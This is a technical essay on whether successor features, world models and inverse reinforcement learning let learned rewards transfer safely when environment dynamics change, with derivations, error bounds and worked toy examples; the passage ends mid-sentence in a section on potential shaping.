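# Does separating environment dynamics from reward let learned values transfer safely to new settings?

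## Values, rewards and dynamics, and what it means to separate them

Reinforcement learning studies how agents, such as a game-playing program, a robot arm, or a model of a rat in a maze, learn from the consequences of their actions to collect as much reward as possible. Many such agents estimate the value of an action, meaning how much reward will follow from it in the long run. This value combines knowledge of where the action leads with knowledge of how good it is to end up there. Since the early 1990s, researchers have built methods that store the two separately, mainly so that an agent with a new goal need not relearn its surroundings. These methods might also let an agent that has learned what is good in one place use that knowledge in a place that works differently and still behave well. Whether they can depends on exactly what the method separates and on whether the reward it stored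 was right to begin with.

### The decision problem

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a reward function and a discount factor. The transition function $P(s'\mid s,a)$, or the dynamics, gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The reward function gives each transition a number $r(s,a,s')$ that expresses how good the transition is in itself. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

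A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The value of an action under a policy is the total reward to expect from taking it and following the policy afterwards, with later rewards shrunk by the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1:

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}^\pi\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\ \Big|\ s_0=s,\ a_0=a\Big)$$

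With $\gamma=0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives after ten steps of delay counts for about 0.35. The value $V^\pi(s)$ of a state is the same quantity when the policy also picks the first action. Values obey a recursion, the Bellman equation, on which most learning methods rest:

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\big(r(s,a,s')+\gamma V^\pi(s')\big)$$

This sum combines dynamics and reward, and nobody can recover them from the total. For example, an agent might walk through a corridor of three rooms, X, Y and Z, in order before the episode ends, receiving each room's reward while in that room. With a discount factor of 0.9, a stored value of 8.1 for room X could come from a reward of 10 in room Z (10 × 0.81) or a reward of 9 in room Y (9 × 0.9). If somebody moves the reward or locks the door between Y and Z, an agent that stored only the 8.1 has to walk the corridor again to learn X's new value.

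### From values to successor features

Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, proposed that an agent should represent a state by the states that tend to follow it. The resulting table is the successor representation. Its entry for a pair of states is the discounted number of visits to $s'$ that the agent can expect when it starts in $s$ and follows policy $\pi$:

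$$M^\pi(s,s')=\mathbb{E}^\pi\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}(s_t=s')\ \Big|\ s_0=s\Big)$$

Here $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 when the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose that reward depends only on the state. The value is then a sum over time of discounted rewards, and one can regroup it by state, multiplying the reward of each state by the discounted number of visits to it:

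$$V^\pi(s)=\sum_{s'}M^\pi(s,s')\,R(s')$$

In the corridor, the row for room X is 1, 0.9, 0.81. A reward of 10 in Z gives X the value 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. If the reward moves to Y, the same row gives X the value 0.9 × 10 = 9, with no further walking.

The dynamics and the policy together determine the table. If $T^\pi$ is the matrix of one-step transition probabilities under the policy, then $M^\pi = I+\gamma T^\pi+\gamma^2 (T^\pi)^2+\dots=(I-\gamma T^\pi)^{-1}$. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) uses this form. The review *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) starts the count one step later, which multiplies the matrix by $T^\pi$ but makes no substantive difference. The policy affects the table considerably. In a small grid example in that review, the expected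 discounted occupancy of one cell, from the same starting cell, is 0.16 under a random policy and 0.66 under the policy that heads straight for the goal.

A table of every state against every other is hopeless for a robot with a camera. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore replaced states with features, a list of measured properties $\phi(s,a,s')$ of each transition, and assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of them, $r=\phi^\top w$. The weights $w$ express what the agent currently wants. One of their examples is an animal for which food and water change in worth as it grows hungry or thirsty: the features stay put and the weights move. Substituting the weighted sum into the definition of value gives

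$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}^\pi\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi_t^\top w\Big)=\mathbb{E}^\pi\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi_t\Big)^{\!\top} w=\psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w$$

where $\phi_t$ stands for the features of the transition at time $t$ and both expectations start from $s$ and $a$. The weights do not vary with time or chance, so they can leave the expectation. What remains, $\psi^\pi(s,a)$, is the vector of successor features: the discounted sum of each feature that the agent can expect after the action. If there is one feature per state, which switches on when the agent is there, the successor features are the successor representation again.

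Any single reward can satisfy the linear assumption, because the reward itself could serve as a feature. The assumption becomes restrictive when one fixed set of features has to express many rewards, including ones that nobody had in mind when choosing the features.

The agent learns the successor features and the weights in different ways. Successor features obey their own Bellman equation, with features in place of reward, so any method for learning values can learn them. The weights come from ordinary regression. In *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025) write this regression as choosing $w$ to minimise the average of $(r-\phi^\top w)^2$ over recorded transitions. If a feature was zero in every recorded transition, its weight has no effect on this average, so the weight keeps whatever value the learner started from, often zero.

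The separation is also incomplete. Although $\psi^\pi$ contains no reward weights, it depends on the policy $\pi$, which the agent usually learned by pursuing some earlier reward. New weights therefore give the correct value of the old behaviour, which may not be the best behaviour for the new goal. Agents with several stored policies reduce this problem by taking, in each state, the action with the highest estimated value under any of them, a rule called generalized policy improvement.

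### Three designs that go by the same name

Researchers describe at least three designs as separating dynamics from reward, and a change in dynamics affects each one differently. Researchers disagree about which of these designs count as "zero-shot" reinforcement learning, in which an agent must handle a new task without further training. Di Ventura and colleagues define the problem as a family of tasks that share one transition function and differ only in reward, and they exclude planning at test time. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026), however, counts world models combined with planning as a family of zero-shot methods.

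**Cached successor features.** The agent stores $\psi^\pi$ for one or more policies, together with the reward weights. Barreto and colleagues remark that only the relevant module needs relearning when either the dynamics or the reward changes, though the rest of their paper deals only with fixed dynamics. The remark is true, but it makes the two cases sound more alike than they are. When the reward changes, the relevant module is a short list of weights. When the dynamics change, it is the whole store of long-run predictions, for every stored policy, at every state from which the agent could reach the altered spot. The algebra shows why. If the one-step matrix changes from $T$ to $T'$ while the policy stays the same, the successor representation changes by

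$$M'-M=\gamma\,M'(T'-T)\,M$$

If $T'$ differs from $T$ only in row $k$, the change in the predictions for state $s$ is proportional to $M'(s,k)$, the discounted number of visits to $k$ from $s$. Locking one door therefore changes the correct predictions for every state from which the agent can reach that door.

Russek and colleagues simulated this case as a detour task. Their agent first explored a maze and learned to reach a reward by the shortest path. They then blocked the path and showed the agent the barrier only by placing the agent right next to it. The agent corrected its predictions for that square but not for the squares between the start and the barrier, so from the start it still headed for the blocked passage. To correct those predictions, it would have had to walk the route again and run into the barrier.

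An agent that **plans with a world model** stores the one-step transition probabilities and a model of the reward, and computes values when it needs them. In value iteration, the textbook method, it repeatedly applies the Bellman equation to every state, taking the best action each time, until the values converge. If the dynamics change, the agent keeps its reward model and re-estimates only the transitions that changed. It then plans again, which updates the values of all affected states, including distant ones. Such an agent passes the detour task on the first attempt.

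Planning with a learned model can require a lot of computation, since each sweep of value iteration takes on the order of $|A||S|^2$ operations, where $|A|$ and $|S|$ are the numbers of actions and states. Carvalho and colleagues also note that a good model of a complex environment is hard to learn. Still, the approach seems to help when layouts change. *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared it with methods that learn a policy or values directly, using recorded data without rewards. Planning generalised better to new layouts, while the direct methods did best with plentiful, high-quality data.

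In a small, fully learned problem, the planner's transition matrix and the successor matrix hold the same information about the policy's movements. Lehnert and Littman (2019), in *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the two matrices correspond one to one, so the transition matrix can be computed from an exact successor representation as $T^\pi=(I-(M^\pi)^{-1})/\gamma$. However, learning that one state leads somewhere new changes only that state's row of the transition matrix, while it can change the successor matrix's rows for every state from which the policy reaches that state.

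*Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) falls between these two designs. It writes the transition probabilities as a weighted sum of known transition features, just as it writes the reward as a weighted sum of reward features. The agent can then combine stored predictions with new weights for both the dynamics and the reward. This calculation applies the new dynamics exactly only to the first transition. From the second step on, the stored predictions still reflect the dynamics under which the agent learned them.

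**A reward inferred from behaviour.** In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner watches a demonstrator without seeing any reward numbers and infers a reward function that would make the demonstrated behaviour a good choice. It then trains a new policy for that reward wherever it is to act. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) introduced a widely known method of this type, designed for transfer to altered environments. When the dynamics change, the learner keeps the reward and relearns the entire policy, by trial and error or by planning with an up-to-date model, so it carries over no outdated predictions. Transfer therefore depends on the inferred reward, but demonstrations from one environment generally fit many rewards, some of which have the old dynamics built into them. Fu and colleagues call a learned reward "disentangled"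 from a set of dynamics if it leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward under every member of the set.

### Safe transfer and two ways to miss it

A learner with finite data will seldom meet the strict requirement of an identical policy. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) relaxes it with a margin $\varepsilon$. A policy optimised for the learned reward under new dynamics may score lower on the true reward than the best policy available there, and the difference is its suboptimality. The learned reward is $\varepsilon$-transferable to a set of dynamics if the suboptimality is at most $\varepsilon$ for every member of the set. The paper's objective also contains a term that favours some randomness in the policy, which guarantees a unique optimum, but the idea does not depend on it.

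Their definition assumes that the agent has fully optimised in the new setting. An agent that runs on cached predictions has not, so its score should be based on the policy it actually follows. With that adjustment, the definition covers all three designs and counts transfer as safe when the agent's behaviour in the new setting loses little true reward. This sense of "safe" is narrow, and using it requires specifying how much loss is acceptable and over what range of changes.

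An agent can perform poorly because its predictions about where its actions lead are outdated, even if it values outcomes correctly. It can also predict an outcome correctly but misjudge its value because its reward is wrong, an error that may have made no difference in training.

An invented example shows how the two errors interact. In training, action 1 always leads to outcome A, worth 1, and action 2 always leads to outcome B, worth 0.5. A third outcome, C, is worth −5, but the agent never encounters it in training, so its learned weight for C stays at 0. In the new setting, action 1 leads to A with probability 0.7 and to C with probability 0.3, while action 2 still leads to B. The true value of action 1 is now 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−5) = −0.8, so the agent should take action 2.

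| Predictions for action 1 | Weight on C | Estimated value of action 1 | Action chosen | True value of that choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old (always A) | Learned, 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.8 |
| Updated (A 0.7, C 0.3) | Learned, 0 | 0.7 | 1 | −0.8 |
| Old (always A) | Correct, −5 | 1 | 1 | −0.8 |
| Updated (A 0.7, C 0.3) | Correct, −5 | −0.8 | 2 | 0.5 |

The unrepaired agent loses 1.3 relative to the best choice. Correcting only the predictions or only the weight leaves the loss at 1.3, while correcting both brings it to zero. An experimenter who tried one repair at a time would conclude that neither error matters. The second row is the more misleading because the estimate falls from 1 to 0.7, so the agent appears to have taken the change into account.

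Neither repair has to be exact, though. If the agent's predictions are correct, it chooses action 2 whenever its weight on C is below about −0.67. If its weight on C is correct, it chooses action 2 as long as it believes that C follows action 1 more than one time in twelve.

The size of the change also matters, because the learned reward causes a loss only for intermediate changes. Let $p$ be the probability that action 1 leads to C, and suppose the agent always knows $p$ but keeps its zero weight. Up to $p=1/12$, action 1 is the better choice and the learned reward transfers perfectly. Between 1/12 and 1/2, the agent still chooses action 1 and loses $6p-0.5$, which rises towards 2.5. Above 1/2, it correctly switches to action 2, but only because A has become too rare.

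An agent that still receives reward would eventually correct both errors through further experience, since visiting C reveals that the outcome is possible and how bad it is, but the agent receives a reward of −5 in the process. A learner that inferred its reward from demonstrations lacks this feedback. If the demonstrator always picks action 1 in training, the demonstrations show only that A is worth more than B, and when the learner later reaches C, it receives no reward signal with which to correct its estimate of zero.

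*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a case similar to outcome C in a grid world named Lavaland. A designer writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. The training map contains no lava, and the reward does not penalise it. On a test map with lava, a robot that follows the reward as written drives straight through the lava. The mistake came from the designer rather than a learning algorithm, but it has the same structure as outcome C, and better predictions would not have prevented it. A reward that did penalise lava would have produced the same behaviour on the training map, so the designer could not have discovered the omission by watching the robot there.

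## What successor features guarantee when the dynamics change

If the agent's reward weights are correct and only its stored predictions can be wrong, several theorems limit how much true reward it can lose. These limits are useful when only the goal changes, but they loosen very quickly once the dynamics change too.

### What the stored predictions contain

The successor matrix $M^\pi=(I-\gamma T^\pi)^{-1}$ leaves out the reward but mixes the dynamics with the policy, because each entry of the one-step matrix averages the transition probabilities over the policy's choices:

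$$T^\pi(s,s')=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a)$$

Different combinations of policy and dynamics can therefore produce the same matrix. For example, an agent on a dry floor that chooses at random between left and right has the same successor matrix as an agent on an icy floor that always tries to go right but slides left half the time. If somebody clears the ice, the second agent's matrix becomes wrong, and the correct one can't be worked out from the old matrix alone.

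Storing a separate table for each first action preserves more information about the dynamics. Let $P_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities for action $a$, and let $M_a$ contain the discounted state visits when the agent takes $a$ first and then follows $\pi$. Then $M_a=I+\gamma P_a M^\pi$, and Lehnert and Littman point out that one can solve this equation for $P_a$. Exact tables for all actions therefore determine the whole transition function. Agents with successor features do not make this calculation, and they generally could not if they use a short list of features in place of states. They multiply the stored predictions by the current weights, so every value they compute still depends on the old dynamics and the old policy.

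### Generalized policy improvement and its bound

An agent with several stored policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n$ can re-evaluate all of them for new weights $w$ and then apply generalized policy improvement:

$$\pi(s)\in\arg\max_a\,\max_i\ \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)^\top w$$

An agent moves along a row of seven rooms, numbered 1 to 7, and an episode ends when it enters room 1 or room 7. It has stored two policies from earlier tasks, Left, which always walks left, and Right, which always walks right. In the new task, entering either end room earns a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent in room 3 values Left at 0.9 (two steps) and Right at 0.73 (four steps), so it goes left. In room 5 it goes right. It always heads for the nearer end, which neither stored policy does.

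The rule cannot make things worse, for a simple reason. An agent that applied it for one step and then followed the stored policy that was best from there would do at least as well as any single stored policy. Applying the rule at the next step as well can only help, and the same goes for every later step. Barreto and colleagues prove a version that allows for errors. If every estimated value is within $\epsilon$ of the truth, then

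$$Q^\pi(s,a)\ \ge\ \max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)-\frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

This compares the agent with its own stored policies, all of which might be poor. A further theorem compares it with the best possible policy. If the stored policies are optimal for weights $w_1,\dots,w_n$, and $\phi_{\max}$ is the greatest length of a feature vector, then

$$Q^*(s,a)-Q^\pi(s,a)\ \le\ \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\phi_{\max}\min_j\|w-w_j\|+\epsilon\Big)$$

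The proof uses the policy of the stored task most similar to the new one. If two reward functions differ by at most $\delta$ per step, the value of any policy under one differs from its value under the other by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. This difference counts twice because it affects both the best attainable value and the value of the reused policy.

The guarantee is conservative. With $\gamma=0.9$, features of length at most 1 and exact predictions, it ensures a loss below 1 only if a stored weight vector is within 0.05 of the new one. In the navigation task that Barreto and colleagues used, three weights vary between −1 and 1, so covering every possible combination to within 0.05 would take more than 15,000 stored policies. Their agent faced only 250 tasks, yet its average return was more than twice that of the better of two alternative methods.

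The bound assumes that all tasks share one transition function and that every reward is an exact weighted sum of the features. Shared dynamics remain a common assumption, which *Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also makes. Policy improvement itself works even in an environment with different dynamics, provided that the agent has the values of its stored policies *in that environment*. Old successor features give those values only if the dynamics have stayed the same.

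Suppose someone locks the door between rooms 1 and 2. The stored predictions still give Left a value of 0.9 from room 3, so the agent walks to the locked door and stays there, earning nothing, when going Right would have earned 0.73. The agent does worse than one of its stored policies, which could not happen if its values were correct.

The theorem does cover one kind of environmental change. Barreto and colleagues remark that a weight can express whether something is available as well as whether it is desirable. If a type of object disappears and the agent's movements stay the same, setting the weight for that object to zero gives the right values. But the weight then combines availability with desirability, which the method was supposed to keep separate. An agent that sets its weight on food to zero because the shop is shut will have no record of food's value when the shop reopens.

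### How far a small change spreads

The formula given earlier for the effect of new dynamics on the successor matrix follows directly from the definition. With the policy fixed, $M^{-1}=I-\gamma T$ and $M'^{-1}=I-\gamma T'$, so

$$M^{-1}-M'^{-1}=\gamma\,(T'-T)$$

Multiplying by $M'$ on the left and by $M$ on the right gives $M'-M=\gamma M'(T'-T)M$. If the reward of each state stays the same, multiplying by the vector of rewards turns this into an exact formula for the change in value:

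$$V'-V=\gamma\,M'\,(T'-T)\,V$$

For each state, the product $(T'-T)V$ gives the change in the average value of the next state, measured in old values. The matrix $M'$ then adds up these changes, weighted by how often the agent will visit each state under the new dynamics. A large change in dynamics can therefore be harmless if it only redirects the agent between states of equal old value.

For a general bound, let $\eta$ be the largest total change in any row of the one-step matrix, meaning the sum of the absolute differences. Moving one per cent of the probability from one next state to another gives $\eta=0.02$, since one entry falls by 0.01 and another rises by 0.01. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no value exceeds $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the entries in each row of $M'$ also sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$. Hence

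$$|V'(s)-V(s)|\ \le\ \frac{\gamma\,\eta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

At $\gamma=0.9$, a total shift of 0.02 gives an error bound of 1.8 on a maximum value of 10. At $\gamma=0.99$, the same shift gives a bound of 198 on a maximum value of 100, which excludes nothing. Both bounds can be halved because any probability one state gains must come from others, but a bound of 99 out of 100 is hardly more informative.

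Much of this looseness reflects a real danger that a small change in the dynamics will greatly reduce value. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 per step for staying in a room, but under the new dynamics it has a one per cent chance at each step of falling into a pit with no reward and no exit. At $\gamma=0.9$ the value of the room drops from 10 to 9.17. At $\gamma=0.99$ it drops from 100 to about 50, because the agent runs the one per cent risk again at every step and later steps count for more.

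Researchers who study planning with imperfect models call this type of bound the simulation lemma. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits it to a 2002 paper by Kearns and Singh and notes that, for a given transition error, the bound on the value error grows with the square of $1/(1-\gamma)$. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) improves the lemma to a bound that is tight, including its constants, and grows less than proportionally with the transition error. Slower growth makes sense in the pit example because an agent that has already fallen in cannot fall again.

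The survey also observes that reward errors change values less than transition errors do. A reward error of at most 0.02 per step shifts values by at most 0.2 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 2 at $\gamma=0.99$, while the limits for a transition error of the same size are 1.8 and 198. This comparison is for errors of equal size, but reward errors can be larger. The total shift in probability can never exceed 2, whereas the weight on a feature the agent has never encountered can be wrong by any amount.

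The same calculation applies to generalized policy improvement when the agent keeps using old predictions. The value error replaces $\epsilon$, which raises the possible loss relative to the best stored policy to $2\gamma\eta/(1-\gamma)^3$. At $\gamma=0.9$ and $\eta=0.02$ this is 36, or 18 with the halved bound, and both exceed the maximum value of 10. The halved figure falls below 1 only if the total shift $\eta$ is below about 0.0011.

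### A bound for changes in both reward and dynamics

Nikulski and colleagues prove a bound in which the stored tasks and the new task may differ in both respects. As far as they know, no earlier method based on successor features and generalized policy improvement had one. In their weighted sum for the transition probabilities, $P(s'\mid s,a)=\chi(s,a,s')^\top p$, the transition features $\chi$ are fixed and the weights $p$ are non-negative and sum to 1. For a drone, the weights might describe the wind. Each task in the library $\mathcal C$ has reward weights $z$ and dynamics weights $q$, and the new task has weights $w$ and $p$. For each stored policy, the agent estimates

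$$r_{w,p}(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_p(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{w,q}(s')$$

where $r_{w,p}(s,a)$ is the expected immediate reward under the new dynamics, and $V_{w,q}$ is the value of the stored policy for the new reward under the *old* dynamics.

The bound measures the mismatch in dynamics by $\kappa_{pq}=\min(2,\,L\|p-q\|)$, where $L$ expresses how strongly the transition probabilities respond to the weights. This number is at least as large as the total shift in probability for any state and action. The theorem then reads:

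$$Q^*-Q^\pi\le\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\min_{(z,q)\in\mathcal C}\big(\underbrace{\phi_{\max}\|w-z\|}_{\text{reward distance}}+\underbrace{\tfrac{\phi_{\max}\|z\|}{1-\gamma}\,\kappa_{pq}}_{\text{dynamics distance}}\big)+\underbrace{\tfrac{\gamma\,\phi_{\max}\|w\|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\max_{(z,q)\in\mathcal C}\kappa_{pq}}_{\text{continuation error}}+\underbrace{\|w\|\,\rho}_{\text{learning error}}\Big)$$

**Reward distance** is the term from the bound of Barreto and colleagues.

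**Dynamics distance** accounts for the loss from reusing a policy that was optimal under somewhat different dynamics. It grows with the size of the stored task's reward weights, because a misdirected step loses more reward when the weights are larger. The minimum is taken over the sum of both distances, so a single stored task has to resemble the new one in both reward and dynamics. A library may have one task with the right reward and another with the right dynamics, but none that is close in both.

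**Continuation error** arises because the estimate follows the new dynamics for one step only.

**Learning error** depends on $\rho$, the largest error in the learned predictions themselves.

If all stored tasks have the new task's dynamics, $\kappa_{pq}$ is zero throughout and the theorem reduces to the earlier bound.

The dynamics distance contains a minimum because one suitable task is enough for the library to contain a good policy. The continuation error contains a maximum because the agent must also recognise that policy, and since it acts on the highest estimate, a single inflated estimate can make it choose the wrong action.

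In the row of rooms, for example, suppose the agent in room 2 knows that the door to room 1 is locked. It correctly computes that pushing left will leave it in room 2. But the stored predictions for Left are still based on an open door and give room 2 a value of 1, so the agent values pushing left at 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Turning right scores at most 0.81, so the agent pushes against the door forever. Adding a policy learned with the door locked doesn't help. Its exact predictions give turning right a value of 0.66, but the agent still prefers the false 0.9. Deleting Left from the library would solve the problem, so an agent that can measure $\kappa_{pq}$ might do better to set aside stored tasks whose dynamics differ too much.

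Knowing the new dynamics for one step lowered the false estimate only from 1 to 0.9. The proof guarantees no greater improvement, because it shows only that the largest error after the correction is at most $\gamma$ times the largest error before it.

The guarantee is correspondingly weak. Let $\gamma=0.9$, let $\phi_{\max}\|w\|=1$, and suppose that every stored task has the right reward weights, exact predictions and a mismatch of 0.02. The dynamics distance then contributes 4 to the bound on the loss, and the continuation error contributes 36. Their sum of 40 is twice the largest possible loss, because values lie between −10 and 10. With a mismatch of 0.001, the contributions shrink to 0.2 and 1.8, which makes the bound informative. In a small grid world, the method chose well far more often than one would expect from these figures, so the theorem is more useful for identifying what matters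 than for predicting the loss.

The theorem also requires that the transition features can express the new dynamics and that the agent knows the weights $p$. For example, it doesn't cover locked doors if nobody included a feature for them. Robust reinforcement learning, an older line of research, doesn't require exact knowledge of the new dynamics. It fixes the reward and looks for the policy that does best under the worst dynamics in a specified set. Nikulski and colleagues consider this approach overly pessimistic because it treats the environment as an adversary.

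### The tie to a policy

An agent could avoid all these prediction errors by relearning its successor features in the new environment, but they would accurately predict only its old behaviour, which may no longer be best. *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Lehnert, Tellex and Littman, 2017) illustrates this limitation with two small decision problems that have identical deterministic dynamics and differ only in the reward for two transitions. The difference changes the best action in one state, which changes the optimal policy's successor features in the state before it. Lehnert and colleagues conclude that the features learned for one optimal policy do not transfer to another and can only serve as a starting point for further learning. A change in dynamics often has the same effect, because it changes which route is best even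 when the goal stays the same.

Lehnert and Littman prove that, in a single task with an exactly linear reward, successor features and ordinary value learning produce the same value estimates after every update, provided that they start from matching estimates and learn from the same experience. Separating reward from predictions helps only when the reward changes. Otherwise the agent learns how good one particular policy is, as any value learner would.

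Such knowledge can even prevent an agent from finding the best policy. In another of their examples, two junctions have equal action values under a policy that picks actions at random. If the agent saves memory by grouping states by their values, it treats the two junctions as one and must choose the same action at both. But the best action is $a$ at one junction and $b$ at the other, so the agent can no longer express an optimal policy.

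Their alternative, the linear successor feature model, places a stronger demand on the features. Let $\phi(s)$ now describe a state. For each action the model has a vector $w_a$ that predicts the immediate reward and a matrix $F_a$ that predicts the successor features:

$$\phi(s)^\top w_a=\mathbb E(r\mid s,a),\qquad \phi(s)^\top F_a=\phi(s)^\top+\gamma\,\mathbb E\big(\phi(s')^\top\bar F\mid s,a\big)$$

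$\bar F$ is the average of the matrices $F_a$ over all actions, which corresponds to a policy that acts at random. The standard method only requires the features to predict immediate rewards, but here they must also contain enough information to predict their own future values after every action.

When the equations hold exactly, $F_a=I+\gamma T_a\bar F$, and one can solve for $T_a$, a one-step transition matrix between features, to get a model that can be used without the policy. The expected reward at the end of any sequence of actions is then $\phi(s)^\top T_{a_1}\cdots T_{a_{t-1}}w_{a_t}$, even if no stored policy would choose that sequence. For features that sort states into groups, Lehnert and Littman prove that if the equations hold for one policy defined on the groups, they hold for every such policy. For imperfect features, they prove that the value error of any policy defined on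 the features is at most $(\varepsilon_r+\gamma\varepsilon_p\|v\|)/(1-\gamma)$, where $\varepsilon_r$ is the largest error in the immediate reward, $\varepsilon_p$ is the largest error in the expected next features, and $v$ is the vector of weights that turns features into values.

In effect, the agent has learned a compact world model. In a new environment, it reuses the grouping of states but relearns the rewards and the transitions between groups. *Reward-Predictive Clustering* (2022) calculates the entry of $w_a$ for each group as the average reward in the recorded transitions that start in that group. The agent therefore needs new data, including new rewards, before it can act well, though less than it would need without the grouping.

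The grouping transfers only if states that were interchangeable in training remain so. Suppose floor colour made no difference in training, so the agent groups red and grey tiles together. If red tiles are slippery in a new building, the agent cannot represent the difference, however much data it collects. Lehnert and Littman saw this problem in a simulated combination lock task, where a grouping that ignored a broken dial hindered learning on a lock in which that dial mattered.

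### What the bounds assume about the reward

None of these results tests whether the reward is right. Each makes an assumption about it:

| Result | What may change | Assumption about the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Bound of Barreto and colleagues | Reward weights | The reward is an exact weighted sum of the features; the agent receives the new weights, or any error in them counts towards $\epsilon$ |
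| Perturbation formula | Dynamics, under a fixed policy | The reward of each state is correct and stays the same |
| Theorem of Nikulski and colleagues | Reward weights and dynamics | The reward is an exact weighted sum of the features, and the agent knows the true weights |
| Bound of Lehnert and Littman | Policy | $\varepsilon_r$ covers the reward error in every state, including states missing from the data |

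Researchers have relaxed the assumption of an exact weighted sum. Reinke and Alameda-Pineda (2023), in *Successor Feature Representations*, set out a bound from a 2018 paper by Barreto and others. Let $r$ be the true reward and $\bar r$ the closest reward that the features can express. The bound then contains the extra term

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\max_{s,a}|r(s,a)-\bar r(s,a)|$$

The term can be large even for ordinary preferences. Suppose a single feature measures how salty a dish is, at levels 0, 0.5 and 1, with rewards of 0, 1 and 0. The best linear fit, even with a constant added, is off by 0.5, so at $\gamma=0.9$ the extra term is 10, equal to the maximum value. Using a separate feature for each level would remove the error. Reinke and Alameda-Pineda generalise this remedy by storing the discounted probability of every feature value, which works for any reward that depends only on the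 features. Their method still assumes that the dynamics are the same across tasks.

One can add the same term to the theorem of Nikulski and colleagues, because replacing $r$ with $\bar r$ changes the value of any policy by at most $\max|r-\bar r|/(1-\gamma)$, and the loss is a difference between two values. By the same argument, if the agent acts on learned weights $\tilde w$ while the true weights are $w$, the loss can grow by up to $2\phi_{\max}\|w-\tilde w\|/(1-\gamma)$. If one weight is off by 5, as with outcome C earlier, this bound is 100 at $\gamma=0.9$ and $\phi_{\max}=1$.

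For a fixed policy, the two sources of error separate exactly. Let $\psi$ be the stored successor features and $\psi'$ the correct ones under the new dynamics. The true value minus the agent's estimate is

$$\psi'^\top w-\psi^\top\tilde w=(\psi'-\psi)^\top\tilde w+\psi'^\top(w-\tilde w)$$

The term with $\psi'-\psi$ comes from outdated predictions, and the agent can remove it by learning the new dynamics. The term with $w-\tilde w$ comes from errors in the weights, each multiplied by how often its feature occurs in the new environment. This term can be large even when the corresponding quantity in training, $\psi^\top(w-\tilde w)$, is zero, as with outcome C.

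## Why behaviour in one environment leaves the reward undetermined

The bounds so far assume the true reward is known. If a learner has to infer it from a demonstrator's actions, many rewards will fit those actions, even after unlimited observation in one environment. Some of these rewards would make quite different behaviour optimal under new dynamics.

### When a reward explains a policy

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. They assumed that the reward depends only on the current state. The reward $R(s)$ is then the same whatever the agent does in $s$, so it cancels when one compares actions, and a policy is optimal exactly when no other action leads to a higher average value in the next state. Since the values under the policy are $M^\pi R$, the condition is

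$$(T^\pi-P_a)\,M^\pi R\ \ge\ 0\quad\text{for every action } a$$

where the inequality must hold in every entry. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives it from the Bellman equation in a few lines.

Each entry is a linear inequality in the rewards, so the solutions form a cone. Doubling a solution gives another solution, and so does adding two of them. A reward of zero everywhere always qualifies, because it makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell therefore needed a further rule to choose among the solutions. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, they penalised the sum of the absolute rewards, which favours rewards that are non-zero in only a few states. This preference for simplicity is reasonable, but the demonstrations provide no evidence for it.

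The condition contains the successor matrix $M^\pi$, so new dynamics change the inequalities that a reward has to satisfy. Suppose a demonstrator can take action $a$, which leads to room A, or action $b$, which leads to room B, and the episode ends after one step in either room. The true reward is 1 in A and 0 in B, and $\gamma=0.9$. The demonstrator always picks $a$, which is optimal whenever $R(A)\ge R(B)$, so a learner might infer $R(A)=1$ and $R(B)=0.8$.

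Now suppose the door of room B begins to stick, so that at each step an agent in B has a probability of one half of staying there for another step. The discounted number of visits to B rises from 1 to $1/(1-0.45)\approx1.82$, and the condition for $a$ to be optimal becomes $R(A)\ge1.82\,R(B)$. The true reward still satisfies this condition, but under the learned reward $a$ is worth 0.9 and $b$ is worth 1.31. The agent therefore goes to B and earns no true reward, even though it knows the new dynamics perfectly and its learned reward explained every demonstration.

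### Potential shaping

The learner in that example saw only which action was best. A demonstrator who sometimes errs reveals more, because the frequency of each error shows how much reward it loses, but one kind of ambiguity remains.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied what one can add to a reward without changing the best policy. Choose any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, and let

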